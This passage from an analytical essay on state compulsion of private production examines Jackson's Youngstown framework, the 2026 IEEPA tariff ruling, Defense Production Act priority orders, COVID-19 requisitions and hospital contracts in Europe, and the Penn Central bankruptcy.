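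Jackson expected the objection that this left the country defenseless in a crisis, and he looked abroad for evidence. The constitution of Weimar Germany let the president suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement. Governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, and after Hitler's government had the rights suspended, they were never restored. Britain fought both world wars under sweeping emergency powers, but Parliament had granted them and could dismiss the ministers who used them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. The American equivalent was for Congress to pass emergency statutes in advance, and by 1939 the Attorney General could list 99 of them.

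### A silent Congress and a defiant President

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court applied Jackson's scheme to an action that Congress had neither authorized nor forbidden. To free the American hostages in Iran, the United States had agreed to release frozen Iranian assets and to send American companies' claims against Iran to an international tribunal, which meant suspending their lawsuits in American courts. Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk in 1952, found that a statute allowed the President to release the assets but that none allowed him to suspend the lawsuits. He upheld the suspension anyway because Congress had passed related laws that gave Presidents wide discretion, had long accepted their settlements of claims against foreign governments, and had not objected to this one. He also thought it more accurate to place a President's actions along a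 spectrum, from express authorization to express prohibition, than in three separate categories.

*Dames & Moore* is hard to reconcile with the steel case on the statutes alone. Related laws that stopped short of granting the disputed power counted against Truman in 1952 but for the President in 1981. The best distinction is that Presidents had settled foreign claims for generations with the knowledge of Congress, while no comparable record existed for peacetime seizures of factories. Congress had also voted down the power Truman claimed.

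A President can win even in Jackson's third category, where he acts against the will of Congress. In 2002 Congress passed a law letting American citizens born in Jerusalem have their passports list Israel as their place of birth. The executive branch refused to comply because the United States did not then recognize any country's sovereignty over the city. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted that the President was defying an act of Congress but ruled for him, holding that the Constitution gives the President alone the power to recognize foreign states and their territory.

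Jackson had said a court would need to take this step, which is drastic because Congress cannot undo the result by passing another law. It is of little help to a President who wants to seize a factory, because Congress clearly has powers over property, commerce and military supply, and a court could hardly hold that the seizure was outside Congress's authority.

### The tariff ruling of 2026

Truman's lawyers had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure and relied on the President's own powers. The lawyers who defended President Trump's emergency tariffs instead conceded that a President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, and relied entirely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). After the President declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, that act lets him, among other things, "regulate" the "importation"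 of foreign property. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners and additional duties on most goods from Canada, Mexico and China.

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that none of the nine verbs in the provision involves raising revenue. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress had given Presidents power over tariffs, it had used words such as "duty" and had usually set limits. The ruling affirmed a lower court decision that had invalidated both sets of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International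 Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

In Jackson's terms, the President's authority to impose the tariffs was at its maximum if the statute covered them and nonexistent if it did not, with no zone of twilight in between. The answer depended on two words in the statute that, as Roberts noted, were 16 words apart.

The six justices disagreed about how to read such words. Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, would require clear authorization before finding that Congress had handed over so important a power, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The government argued that emergency statutes should be exempt because their whole purpose is to give the President flexibility. Roberts answered with Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the other three in the majority, thought that ordinary methods of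 reading a statute were enough, so only three justices supported requiring clear words in emergency statutes.

The Court also did not say whether or how the government should refund the tariff money. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, reports a 2025 estimate that put the sum at more than $200 billion. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* gives a lower figure of over $130 billion collected, and adds that the administration imposed replacement tariffs within hours under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days. Truman could similarly have fallen back on section 18 in 1952, with its narrower power over military orders.

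### How much turns on reading silence

Critics can object that Jackson's categories do not decide hard cases, because a judge must first determine what Congress wanted, and Congress often has not said. In the steel case, Frankfurter and Vinson drew opposite conclusions from the same record. Frankfurter thought that by rejecting the 1947 amendment Congress had in effect told the President "You may not seize". Vinson saw only that no statute prohibited seizure. Because Congress had authorized seizures in less urgent cases, he thought it odd to infer that it wanted to forbid them in more urgent ones.

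Vinson had a fair point that a failed amendment is not a statute, because it has not passed both houses and no President has had a chance to sign or veto it. Members may also vote against a proposal because they think it unnecessary. In 1941 some opponents of a seizure bill said it was unnecessary because the President already had the power.

Frankfurter answered that congressional silences differ. Guessing what Congress would have wanted on a subject it never considered is risky, but in 1947, after a recent wave of strikes and seizures, Congress had debated seizure directly and chosen another procedure instead. That unusually full record makes the steel case a poor example for the critics. Their objection has more force against *Dames & Moore*, where the Court treated a lack of protest from Congress as a kind of consent.

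Jackson could also reply that he never promised a formula, and that he expected cases in the zone of twilight to depend more on events than on abstract theories of law. His scheme is more useful for determining what each side must prove. A President who claims authorization must point to words in a statute, and one who defies Congress must show that the Constitution keeps Congress out of the matter entirely. That was enough to decide the case in 1952, because the government had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure.

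This reply seems to me too generous if it is meant to make the middle category predictable.

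## Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

Justice Clark thought Truman could have ordered the steel that weapons makers needed and left the mills with their owners. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War, lets a President do much the same for almost any product through priority orders and allocations. Neither is a seizure, because the firm keeps its plant and gets paid, but it has to change which customers it serves first.

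### Seven titles, three of them still in force

The original act had seven titles, covering priorities and allocations (I), the requisition and condemnation of property (II), government money for expanding production (III), prices and wages (IV), labor disputes (V), credit (VI) and general provisions (VII). Levin's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025), the testimony of a Congressional Research Service analyst, reports that Congress let Titles II, IV, V and VI lapse after the Korean War. None of them remained in force after 1953. A President can no longer use the act to take a company's property, settle a strike or restrict lending. Section 104 also rules out wage and price controls under the act unless Congress authorizes them in advance.

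Under Title I, the President can still place a priority order with anyone he finds capable of filling it, if he thinks this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. He can also give priority to an order between two private companies, such as a shipbuilder and its subcontractor. Employment contracts are exempt, so although the government can order a factory to make shells, it cannot use Title I to order anyone to work there.

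The President must make a finding before using an allocation to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that meeting defense needs would otherwise cause appreciable hardship in that market. The statute requires this finding only for control of the general market, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition for any use of Title I.

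The act's definition of "national defense" extends well beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The government can therefore issue a priority order in response to a hurricane, for example.

Under Title III, the President can offer companies loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy, and the government can install equipment in private factories. For most of these measures, he must first determine that the product is essential to the national defense, that industry will not provide it in time without help, and that the chosen measure is the most cost-effective and practical. He also needs an act of Congress if the measures for one shortfall exceed $50 million. He can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall.

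Under Title VII, the government can subpoena information about industry and approve voluntary agreements among competitors, who then have a defense against antitrust claims. It can also train a reserve of business executives to take government jobs in an emergency.

### How a rated order works

Presidents delegate the power to place priority orders. Levin explains that President Obama's 2012 executive order gives this power to six cabinet secretaries for their own sectors, with Commerce responsible for most industrial goods. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that a program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense before anyone uses Title I to support it.

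A rated order is either DO or DX. A DO order takes precedence over unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both. When two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. The Defense Department reserves DX for a few programs that its Secretary or Deputy Secretary has approved. Each rated order must include its rating, a delivery date, a signature, and a statement that federal rules require the supplier to comply.

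The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, although an emergency order may allow only hours. The supplier must refuse a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. It must also refuse a DO order that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted.

Companies that sell parts to the supplier must pass the rating on to their own suppliers. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the government can ask a court for an injunction. The government would need another statute, such as section 18 of the Selective Service Act, to take over the plant.

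Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a week. A city water utility has ordered 400 for delivery over the next four weeks, and a chemical company has ordered 300 for the three weeks after that. A naval shipyard then places a DO order for 200 pumps of the same model, due in two weeks. The factory makes the shipyard's pumps in weeks 1 and 2, the utility's in weeks 3 to 6 and the chemical company's in weeks 7 to 9, so both civilian customers wait two extra weeks. If each pump needs a motor from an outside supplier, the factory puts the DO rating on its order for 200 motors, and the motor maker's other customers may have to wait as well.

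After the first week, a missile program places a DX order for 100 pumps, due at the end of week 2. The factory makes those next and delays the shipyard's second 100 pumps until week 3, which pushes the civilian orders back another week. The factory still makes 100 pumps a week and receives $10,000 for each pump. If the shipyard had asked for 300 pumps in two weeks, the factory would have had to refuse that date and offer the end of week 3, because the rating does not require it to build another production line.

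The utility's contract charges the factory $50,000 for each week of delay, or $150,000 for the three weeks. Section 707 of the act protects the factory from this claim. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The utility therefore bears the cost of the delay. It probably has no claim against the government either, since the Supreme Court refused compensation to the customer whose steel the government had requisitioned.

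During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered some 90 jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because the government had pressed manufacturers to put military work first, often without formal priority ratings. A trial court awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In 1976 an appeals court threw out the award and held that section 707, which shields companies from liability for complying with orders under the Act, covered the informal requests too.

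Section 707 is less helpful to a company when the product it was ordered to make turns out to be dangerous. In the 1960s the government used the act to make chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans sued, and the manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two of the companies sought reimbursement from the government. The Supreme Court rejected their claims, partly because section 707 gives a company a defense against claims but no right to repayment.

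### From copper allotments to hurricane repairs

Ratings work badly when too many buyers have them. If a mill can make 100 tons of copper and receives orders with the same rating for 150, it cannot tell from the ratings which 50 tons the country can best do without. The government had this problem in the Second World War, and in July 1951 it brought back its wartime solution, the Controlled Materials Plan, for steel, copper and aluminum.

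Under the plan, federal agencies estimated how much of each metal their programs would need in the next quarter. A central office cut the requests to fit the expected supply, and the agencies divided their shares among manufacturers, who could then order that much metal from the mills. Civilian manufacturers needed allotments too, so officials had to decide how much metal should go to cars or farm machinery, which is much harder than giving the Navy's orders priority.

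Most rated orders since then have been routine. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 a year, usually by adding a DO rating to a contract the supplier wanted. The supplier may notice the rating only when two delivery dates conflict.

Civilian uses are much rarer. Levin reports that after several hurricanes in 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 rated orders and contracts for housing construction and electrical system repairs between late August and the end of November. In 2022 the Biden administration used Title I during a shortage of infant formula so that formula makers could get ingredients before other buyers.

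### Ventilators, masks and vaccines

On March 27, 2020, President Trump signed a memorandum telling his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors accept ventilator contracts. GM had already announced that it would build ventilators at its plant in Kokomo, Indiana, with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker. In April the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I to order 30,000 ventilators from GM for $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. GM had to deliver them all by the end of August, and the two companies finished at about that time.

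The dispute with 3M concerned who would get masks the company was already making. In early April Trump directed officials to use the act to obtain N95 respirators, masks that filter out most airborne particles. By then 3M had doubled its worldwide production. The company said the administration had also asked it to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America, and warned that other countries would retaliate. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its factory in China, and could keep exporting to Canada and Latin America.

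FEMA also used the allocation power that April to issue a rule letting the government hold exports of certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves at the border while it decided whether to keep them for American use.

In Operation Warp Speed, the federal program to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines, the government put priority ratings on vaccine contracts, which moved vaccine makers ahead of other drug companies for filters, plastic bags and factory time. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for a disease that can damage eyesight. Horizon said government vaccine orders had taken up capacity at Catalent, the contractor that made the drug. Supplies did not return to normal until the following spring.

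The ratings also affected vaccine makers abroad. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. That June the administration removed the ratings from supplies for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines American regulators had not authorized. The suppliers could then decide which orders to fill first.

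### More output or a different queue

GM's ventilators were new output, but compulsion probably had little to do with it. The company had started before Trump's memorandum, and the contract was worth nearly half a billion dollars. The rating could help GM get parts ahead of other buyers, including other ventilator makers, but many suppliers would presumably have favored ventilators over car parts in April 2020 anyway. The masks Americans received, by contrast, came mainly from a factory abroad.

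A defender of priority orders could reply that changing who gets supplied first can increase the output of what matters most. Suppose a missing filter is holding up a batch of 100,000 vaccine doses. If the filter maker sends its next filter to the vaccine plant instead of a cosmetics company, the country gets 100,000 more doses even though the filter maker has made no extra filters.

This is a good argument for using ratings at bottlenecks, provided that officials know where the bottlenecks are and what the part would otherwise have been used for. Patients taking Tepezza lost access to it because of a similar choice. The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA acknowledged it may have had too few trained staff to manage the act during the pandemic, which may have added to confusion among agencies. If every supplier is already at full capacity, the government needs new factories, which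 orders to existing ones cannot provide quickly.

### Mostly money in 2025 and 2026

Recent Presidents have relied heavily on Title III, which lets the government pay for those factories. Congress appropriated about $952 million for it from fiscal 2010 to 2019. Since fiscal 2020, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act as a whole, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion more for fiscal 2027.

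In April 2026 President Trump issued several determinations on energy under Title III. In October he announced up to $150 million for refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). He waived statutory requirements to speed up the spending, as the law firm Akin describes in its summary, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

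The government has also used Title III to become a shareholder. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earths in the United States, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The company's filings cited Section 303 as the authority. That section lets the President "make provision" for purchases and other incentives but does not mention shares.

Even when the war with Iran raised concerns about missile stocks, the administration turned to the act's provision on voluntary agreements. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official who wanted companies to "collaborate and solve our problems for us". The request is reasonable if the companies are already making missiles as fast as they can.

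Grabow (2026) of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues in *The Defense Production Act* that the act has become a general tool of presidential intervention, which administrations of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. The spending and the broad definition of national defense support his point about subsidies. But a refinery that accepts a grant still decides which orders to fill, so the growth of Title III is not evidence that the government is compelling more production.

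A reported federal order to Sable Offshore, an oil company in California, would be a real example of compulsion under Title I. The order concerned a coastal pipeline that ruptured in 2015 under an earlier owner. Sable had been trying to restart the pipeline over state regulators' objections. If the reports are right, the government ordered Sable to do what it already wanted, and the order mainly helped the company in its dispute with the state. Sable could argue that a federal order overrides California's permit rules and that section 707 protects it from penalties for obeying. That argument is open to challenge because Title I gives federal orders priority over other contracts and does not mention state permits.

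### Expiry and reform

Most of the act has always had an expiry date, and Congress has extended it at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes late. The act's main powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again on September 30, 2025. A spending law that Trump signed on November 12, 2025, ended the second lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025). The law extended the act only to January 30, 2026, and Congress later moved the date to September 30 of that year.

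Some provisions survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent sections, including the ban on wage and price controls, the liability shield in section 707 and the provision on voluntary agreements. The government can also use other statutes to place military orders. In January 1991, during the earlier lapse, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that let officials demand priority under section 18 of the Selective Service Act and similar laws. Those laws mainly cover military needs, so they would do little to secure ventilators or infant formula.

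Congress extended the act by less than eleven weeks, from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The text before the U.S. Congress shows the extension in section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which began as a trade bill called H.R. 6500. The Senate passed the law 90–6 on August 8 and the House passed it 370–48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

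Government funding runs out on the same day as the act. At the end of November Congress had not agreed on what would follow, though another temporary funding measure looked inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A new funding law would be an obvious place to extend the act again, but funding the government does not by itself extend it.

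The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. It would also limit the President's use of the priority power to addressing a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency. He can now use it whenever he considers an order necessary or appropriate for the national defense. If the new condition is enacted as the Congressional Research Service describes it, the Pentagon would need such an emergency to prioritize even routine peacetime orders, such as pumps for a submarine.

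This may restrain a President less than it seems to. Dozens of declared national emergencies are in force at any time, and Trump declared one over trade deficits to justify his tariffs. An order would still have to address the emergency, so a company might have grounds to challenge one that had little to do with it. The bill would also widen the definition of national defense to include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies, giving a President a clearer basis for ordering ventilators in another pandemic.

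The bill's limits on Title III are more specific. The government could not use the act to acquire shares if it would then hold 15 percent or more of a company, and it would have to seek to sell any shares as soon as commercially feasible. The bill would remove the emergency waiver that Presidents have used to avoid the conditions on Title III spending. But it would also drop the requirement for an act of Congress for projects above $50 million. Officials would instead only have to notify the committees of projects above $100 million.

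The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on April 15, 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. Republicans lose control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Any bill not enacted by then expires with the old Congress, so supporters would have to reintroduce it.

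## Requisition of hospitals, masks and factories in Europe in 2020

In 2020 American officials could use the Defense Production Act to order ventilators but no longer to requisition them. Officials in Spain, France and Italy could requisition what they needed under statutes already in force. All three are civil-law countries, where the law rests more on codes and statutes than on earlier court decisions.

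*Requisizione immobili* (2020), by the Italian builders' association ANCE, contrasts requisition with expropriation. Expropriation takes ownership of a building so that the state can carry out public works, while requisition takes only its temporary use, for which the Civil Code promises the owner a "just indemnity". But a used mask can't be given back, so requisitioning masks amounts to a forced sale.

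An export ban leaves goods with their owner. When Germany stopped most exports of masks in early March 2020, a German wholesaler could still sell to any German buyer, and the ban did not require the government to pay. A bulk contract, such as those Ireland and England signed with private hospitals, lets the state use property on terms the owner has accepted, whereas a requisition does not need the owner's consent.

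### What the decrees allowed

Spain declared a state of alarm, the mildest of the three emergency regimes in its constitution, on March 14, 2020. The decree let the health minister requisition goods and temporarily occupy factories and private clinics. The next day, Ministerio de Sanidad's *Orden SND/232/2020, de 15 de marzo* (2020) put private hospitals, with their staff and equipment, at the disposal of the regional governments that run Spain's public health services. The order lapsed with the state of alarm on June 21.

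According to *La indemnización de los daños causados por las medidas de intervención*, a legal article on compensation for the affected companies, the decree only repeated a power that ordinary health law already contained. The government left out the passage on this power when it declared another state of alarm in October 2020.

France concentrated on masks. On March 3 the prime minister requisitioned all mask stocks and production in the country, according to the health ministry's written answer in the Assemblée nationale's *Covid2019*. Mask makers kept their factories, but the state had first claim on everything they made. A decree of March 20 kept surgical masks made or already held in France under requisition until May 31. *Décret n° 2020-281 du 20 mars 2020* (2020), from the legal department of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), explains that officials could also take some or all imported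 masks, but only by a separate ministerial order.

Article 6 of Italy's Decree-Law 18/2020, issued on March 17, let the head of the Civil Protection Department requisition medical supplies, and any other movable goods needed for the emergency, from any public or private holder. He could take ownership of the goods or use them temporarily. Prefects, who represent the central government in the provinces, could requisition hotels to house people in quarantine.

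The Italian decree also set compensation at the goods' market value on December 31, 2019, regardless of later changes in supply or demand. For temporary use, the state paid one-sixtieth of that value for each month or part of a month. If a patient monitor sold for €3,000 at the end of 2019 and €6,000 by March, its owner would get €3,000 for a permanent seizure or €150 for three months' use. For a hotel, the state paid 0.42 percent of the building's market value each month, or €42,000 for a building worth €10 million.

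A fixed date avoids the dispute the Ohio ventilator maker would have had over how much of a price increase the government's own buying had caused. It is fair to a hospital supplier who stocked up in 2019. But a trader who bought the monitor for €5,000 in February would lose €2,000 if the state kept it, and would have good reason not to buy another.

### Whether requisition kept masks out of France

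When French officials requisitioned masks, they gave the owner a receipt for claiming compensation, according to guidance from the employers' federation MEDEF. Under French requisition law, compensation covers the owner's costs and a normal return on labor and capital, but not the extra profit he could have made by selling freely.

The risk of requisition may have discouraged companies from importing masks. Suppose an importer pays 50 cents for a mask in China and expects to sell it in France for 70. If he sees an even chance that officials will take the shipment and repay only his costs, his expected profit falls from 20 cents to 10. That may not be enough to cover the risk that the supplier never delivers or that the masks fail inspection. Compensation is even less useful to an employer who wanted the masks for his own workers.

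The French government appeared to take companies' fear of losing mask shipments seriously. It said it had issued the March 20 decree to ease supply. The decree let each company import up to 5 million masks over any three months. Larger imports needed permission, and the state could requisition some or all of them, according to an answer in the Assemblée nationale. On March 23, MEDEF Gard, a local branch of the employers' federation, told companies in *Covid-19 : suppression de la réquisition des masques* (2020) that they could now buy masks abroad for their employees and that customs would no longer block them. Companies therefore had reason to fear losing shipments earlier in March.

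Isabelle Braun-Lemaire, the head of French customs, told an Assemblée nationale inquiry under oath that mask imports had risen by 3,000 percent compared with 2019, and that importers were coming to the tarmac to collect their goods. But her figure covers the whole crisis, so it does not show what happened when the rules changed. It also includes the state's own purchases. In spring 2020, the junior minister Adrien Taquet told the Assemblée nationale that the government had ordered nearly 3 billion masks for health workers in two months and was distributing 100 million a week, 45 million of them to health workers.

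Requisition cannot explain how the shortage began. *Masques*, an investigation by Philippin, Rouget and Turchi (2020) for the news site Mediapart, reports that the French government had hidden a lack of masks since January and neglected offers to import more. Those offers show that sellers existed, but they are weak evidence against the deterrence argument, because a trader who offers masks to the government has no reason to fear that the government will take them.

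Private imports also risked diverting masks from the health system. The employers' notice asked companies to avoid four suppliers that the French health system was using, which suggests that officials expected companies to bid for the same masks. The deputy Jean-Paul Lecoq complained in the Assemblée nationale's *Réquisition des masques* that companies were importing masks for their employees that did not necessarily reach health workers. The rules allowed an importer to bring in 4 million masks for office workers. Requisition probably deterred some imports between March 3 and March 20, but nobody seems to have measured how many, or how many of those masks would have gone to hospitals.

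The government defended the system mainly by pointing to the contracts that followed, saying the requisition had secured the full cooperation of mask producers and importers in France. These contracts look like agreements made under threat, because a factory owner gains little by refusing to sell to a state that can already take everything he makes. His signature is therefore not good evidence that the threat was unnecessary.

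France also requisitioned masks meant for hospitals in other countries. In March its officials seized several million at the Lyon warehouse of Mölnlycke, a Swedish maker of medical supplies. Some were bound for Italy and Spain, where the epidemic was worse. Sweden protested, and France eventually released some of the masks. A European distributor that keeps its stock in one country therefore risks losing all of it to that country's government, even if customers elsewhere have ordered it.

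### Hospitals by contract in Ireland and England

Ireland and England gained the use of private hospitals about as quickly as Spain did, without requisitioning them. Ireland's government decided on March 16 that it needed more acute beds and reached an agreement with the private hospitals on March 30. That day the public hospitals had 111 Covid-19 patients in intensive care, more than twice as many as a week earlier, according to the Irish parliament's record (Oireachtas, 2020). All 18 private hospitals signed. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public system, got about 2,500 beds, including more than 100 for critical care.

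The HSE had use of the hospitals' entire capacity until the end of June. It reimbursed their operating costs, which they had to prove by showing their accounts, and paid no profit. A French mask maker could claim about the same after a requisition, but the Irish hospitals had agreed to these terms. Galway Clinic's accounts show that its profits fell by €3.1 million in 2020, which the company blamed on the epidemic and the agreement, according to Business Post's *Galway Clinic blames profit drop on Covid-19 agreement with HSE*.

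The public hospitals coped better than officials had feared. HSE managers told parliament's Public Accounts Committee that private hospitals had carried out 50,000 procedures for public patients, but much of the capacity stood idle, according to The Irish Times' *HSE never used more than 45% of private hospital capacity during pandemic*. Anderson, a finance manager at the HSE, later put the cost at €289.2 million. Of this, €271.1 million went to the hospitals, €14 million went to consultants who worked only in private practice, and €4.1 million covered patients whose treatment continued past June.

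The government let the agreement end in June and bought much less capacity the next time. Under a new deal in January 2021, which all 18 hospitals also signed, the HSE could get up to 15 or 30 percent of their capacity, according to the Oireachtas' *Hospital Services* (2021).

On March 21, 2020, NHS England, which runs England's public health service, announced that it had bought the entire capacity of 200 private hospitals, including 8,000 beds and 1,200 ventilators. It promised to pay the hospitals' operating costs regardless of how many NHS patients they treated. In return, the hospitals agreed to make no profit and to open their accounts to auditors.

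The contracted private hospitals treated very few people with Covid-19. In April 2020 these patients occupied 0.62 percent of the contracted beds, or about 50 of the 8,000, according to BMJ Group's *New data shows some private hospitals treated few inpatients*. On April 12, when the number of Covid-19 inpatients in England peaked, NHS hospitals had 18,921 of them and the private hospitals had 52.

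This is a poor measure of the contract's value, because the NHS also wanted infection-free places to treat people with cancer and other urgent conditions. *NHS Partnerships One Year On* (2021), a report by the private hospitals' trade association, IHPN, counts more than 3 million NHS procedures over twelve months. But that total includes 1.8 million outpatient appointments, which are much less scarce than intensive care beds or operating theaters.

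The more serious problem was idle capacity after the first wave. Documents leaked to HSJ, a trade journal, indicated that two-thirds of the capacity the NHS had bought went unused over the summer, while waits for operations grew. Public notices suggested that the contracts cost about £400 million a month, which would mean the NHS was spending roughly £270 million a month on unused capacity. It renegotiated the contracts in August to tie most payments more closely to the number of patients treated, and dropped some hospitals from September 7, according to NHS England (2020).

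The total cost is still uncertain. *For Whose Benefit?*, by the Centre for Health and the Public Interest (CHPI), a think tank critical of the contract, estimated it at between £2 billion and £5 billion. CHPI later obtained the contracts through freedom of information requests, but NHS England had removed all the financial details. CHPI's *The Devil is in the Detail* (2023) reports that more than two years of spending data that NHS England should have published were also missing. Open-book accounting is of limited use to taxpayers when only the two parties can see the accounts.

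CHPI told Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry that compelling private hospitals to help would have saved lives. The hospitals had continued treating thousands of paying patients, and CHPI calculated that the NHS could have treated another million people if they had devoted all their resources to it. This is a fair criticism of the contract, under which the NHS paid the hospitals' full costs but still let them treat private patients. However, a stricter contract could have banned private work as effectively as a government order.

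The leaked documents also suggest that requisitioning beds would not have solved the summer's problem, because the beds would still have stayed empty if no one sent patients to them. Insiders blamed confusion and poor communication about the contracts, and some thought the contracts unnecessary.

Private hospitals were also unusually willing to consent in March 2020, because they were losing many of their customers and the government was offering to pay their wages and rent. The Irish and English contracts show that a state may not need to compel owners who have little other business. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened if private hospitals had been full of wealthy patients offering to pay more.

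### What the Spanish courts decided

An owner whose property the Spanish state requisitions has a strong claim to payment but may have to wait for it. In March 2020 the Civil Guard, a national police force, took medical supplies from a company's warehouse in the region of Castile and León. The central government's delegate approved the seizure on March 25. The state would keep single-use goods and return the rest when the regional health authority no longer needed them. The delegate also recognized the company's right to compensation, and the company filed its claim in May.

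The Supreme Court ruled for the company on February 14, 2025 (Iglesias Sevillano 2025, *Jurisdicción contencioso-administrativa y responsabilidad patrimonial*). By then no one disputed that the company should get some compensation. The central government argued that the region should pay, because the region had used the goods and saved the cost of finding them elsewhere. The court ruled that the central government had to pay because it had ordered the requisition.

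The court based the price on the ordinary rules for expropriating movable property, which are meant to reflect the goods' real value. It added value-added tax and a supplement of 5 percent of the goods' value, which Spanish law gives owners for losing something they would have preferred to keep. The state also had to pay up to €4,000 of the company's legal costs, plus tax.

Businesses that the state had closed did much worse. On October 31, 2023, Spain's Supreme Court rejected the first claim for losses from the pandemic restrictions (Lozano Cutanda, 2023, *El Tribunal Supremo restringe la responsabilidad del Estado legislador por los daños*). It reasoned that the restrictions were proportionate and that everyone had a duty to bear them. Later rulings rejected claims over shops, nightclubs, airlines and bus travel. In April 2024 the court dismissed a claim for €118 million by a group of companies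 (Ministerio de la Presidencia, Justicia y Relaciones con las Cortes, 2025), and the companies took their case against Spain to the European Court of Human Rights.

The Spanish court thus made much the same distinction as the American court that refused to compensate the owners of closed gold mines. The state compensates a company for taking €100,000 worth of its gloves, but not a restaurant that lost €100,000 because the state closed it. The principle against singling out individual owners helps explain the difference, but a closure can cost a restaurant more than a requisition costs a wholesaler.

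Private hospitals in Spain are harder to classify because the state used some of them and restricted others. The law professor Busto Lago argues in *La responsabilidad del Estado por la puesta a disposición de bienes privados* (2024) that owners who had to put their hospitals at the state's disposal can claim compensation under the general laws on emergencies and expropriation, even though the 2020 rules did not mention compensation. The Supreme Court has since held that the state owes private health centers nothing for losses from its restrictive measures during the pandemic, according to a case note in the *Revista española de derecho administrativo* (2025).

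Busto Lago's argument is still convincing where a regional government filled a hospital's wards with its own patients, because the state used the owner's property much as it used the company's gloves. The argument is weaker for a hospital that canceled its operations, kept its beds ready and never received a patient, because that owner's losses look more like the restaurant's. Yet empty beds kept ready were a large part of what Ireland and England had agreed to pay for.

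## Reorganization by statute in the case of Penn Central and Conrail

Spain's order to keep private hospitals available lasted about three months, but bankrupt American railroads in the early 1970s had to keep running at a loss for years. The public needed the trains, even if the creditors would have done better to sell the track. Congress eventually used a forced reorganization, in which a legislature moves the assets of a bankrupt but indispensable business into a new company and lets a court set the price. The owners lost their lines permanently, whereas the government had returned the railroads to their owners after the wartime seizure of 1917.

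### Why ordinary bankruptcy failed

The Pennsylvania Railroad and the New York Central merged in 1968 to form Penn Central, which had to take in the failing New Haven railroad as a condition of the merger. Penn Central went bankrupt in June 1970. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the railroad had 20,000 miles of track and carried more than a fifth of all freight cars loaded in the United States. It lost about $851 million between mid-1970 and the end of 1973, by which time seven other railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were also in bankruptcy.

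A bankruptcy court can reorganize a business or let the creditors liquidate it. In a reorganization, creditors exchange their claims for securities in a smaller company, which must earn enough to give those securities value. The court overseeing Penn Central's bankruptcy found that the railroad could not become profitable within a reasonable time. Its trustees had reported in 1971 that its public duties in some areas could not be profitable "no matter who the operator is, or how efficient". Railroad bankruptcy law also provided no way to merge several bankrupt networks or to put large sums of federal money into the combined railroad.

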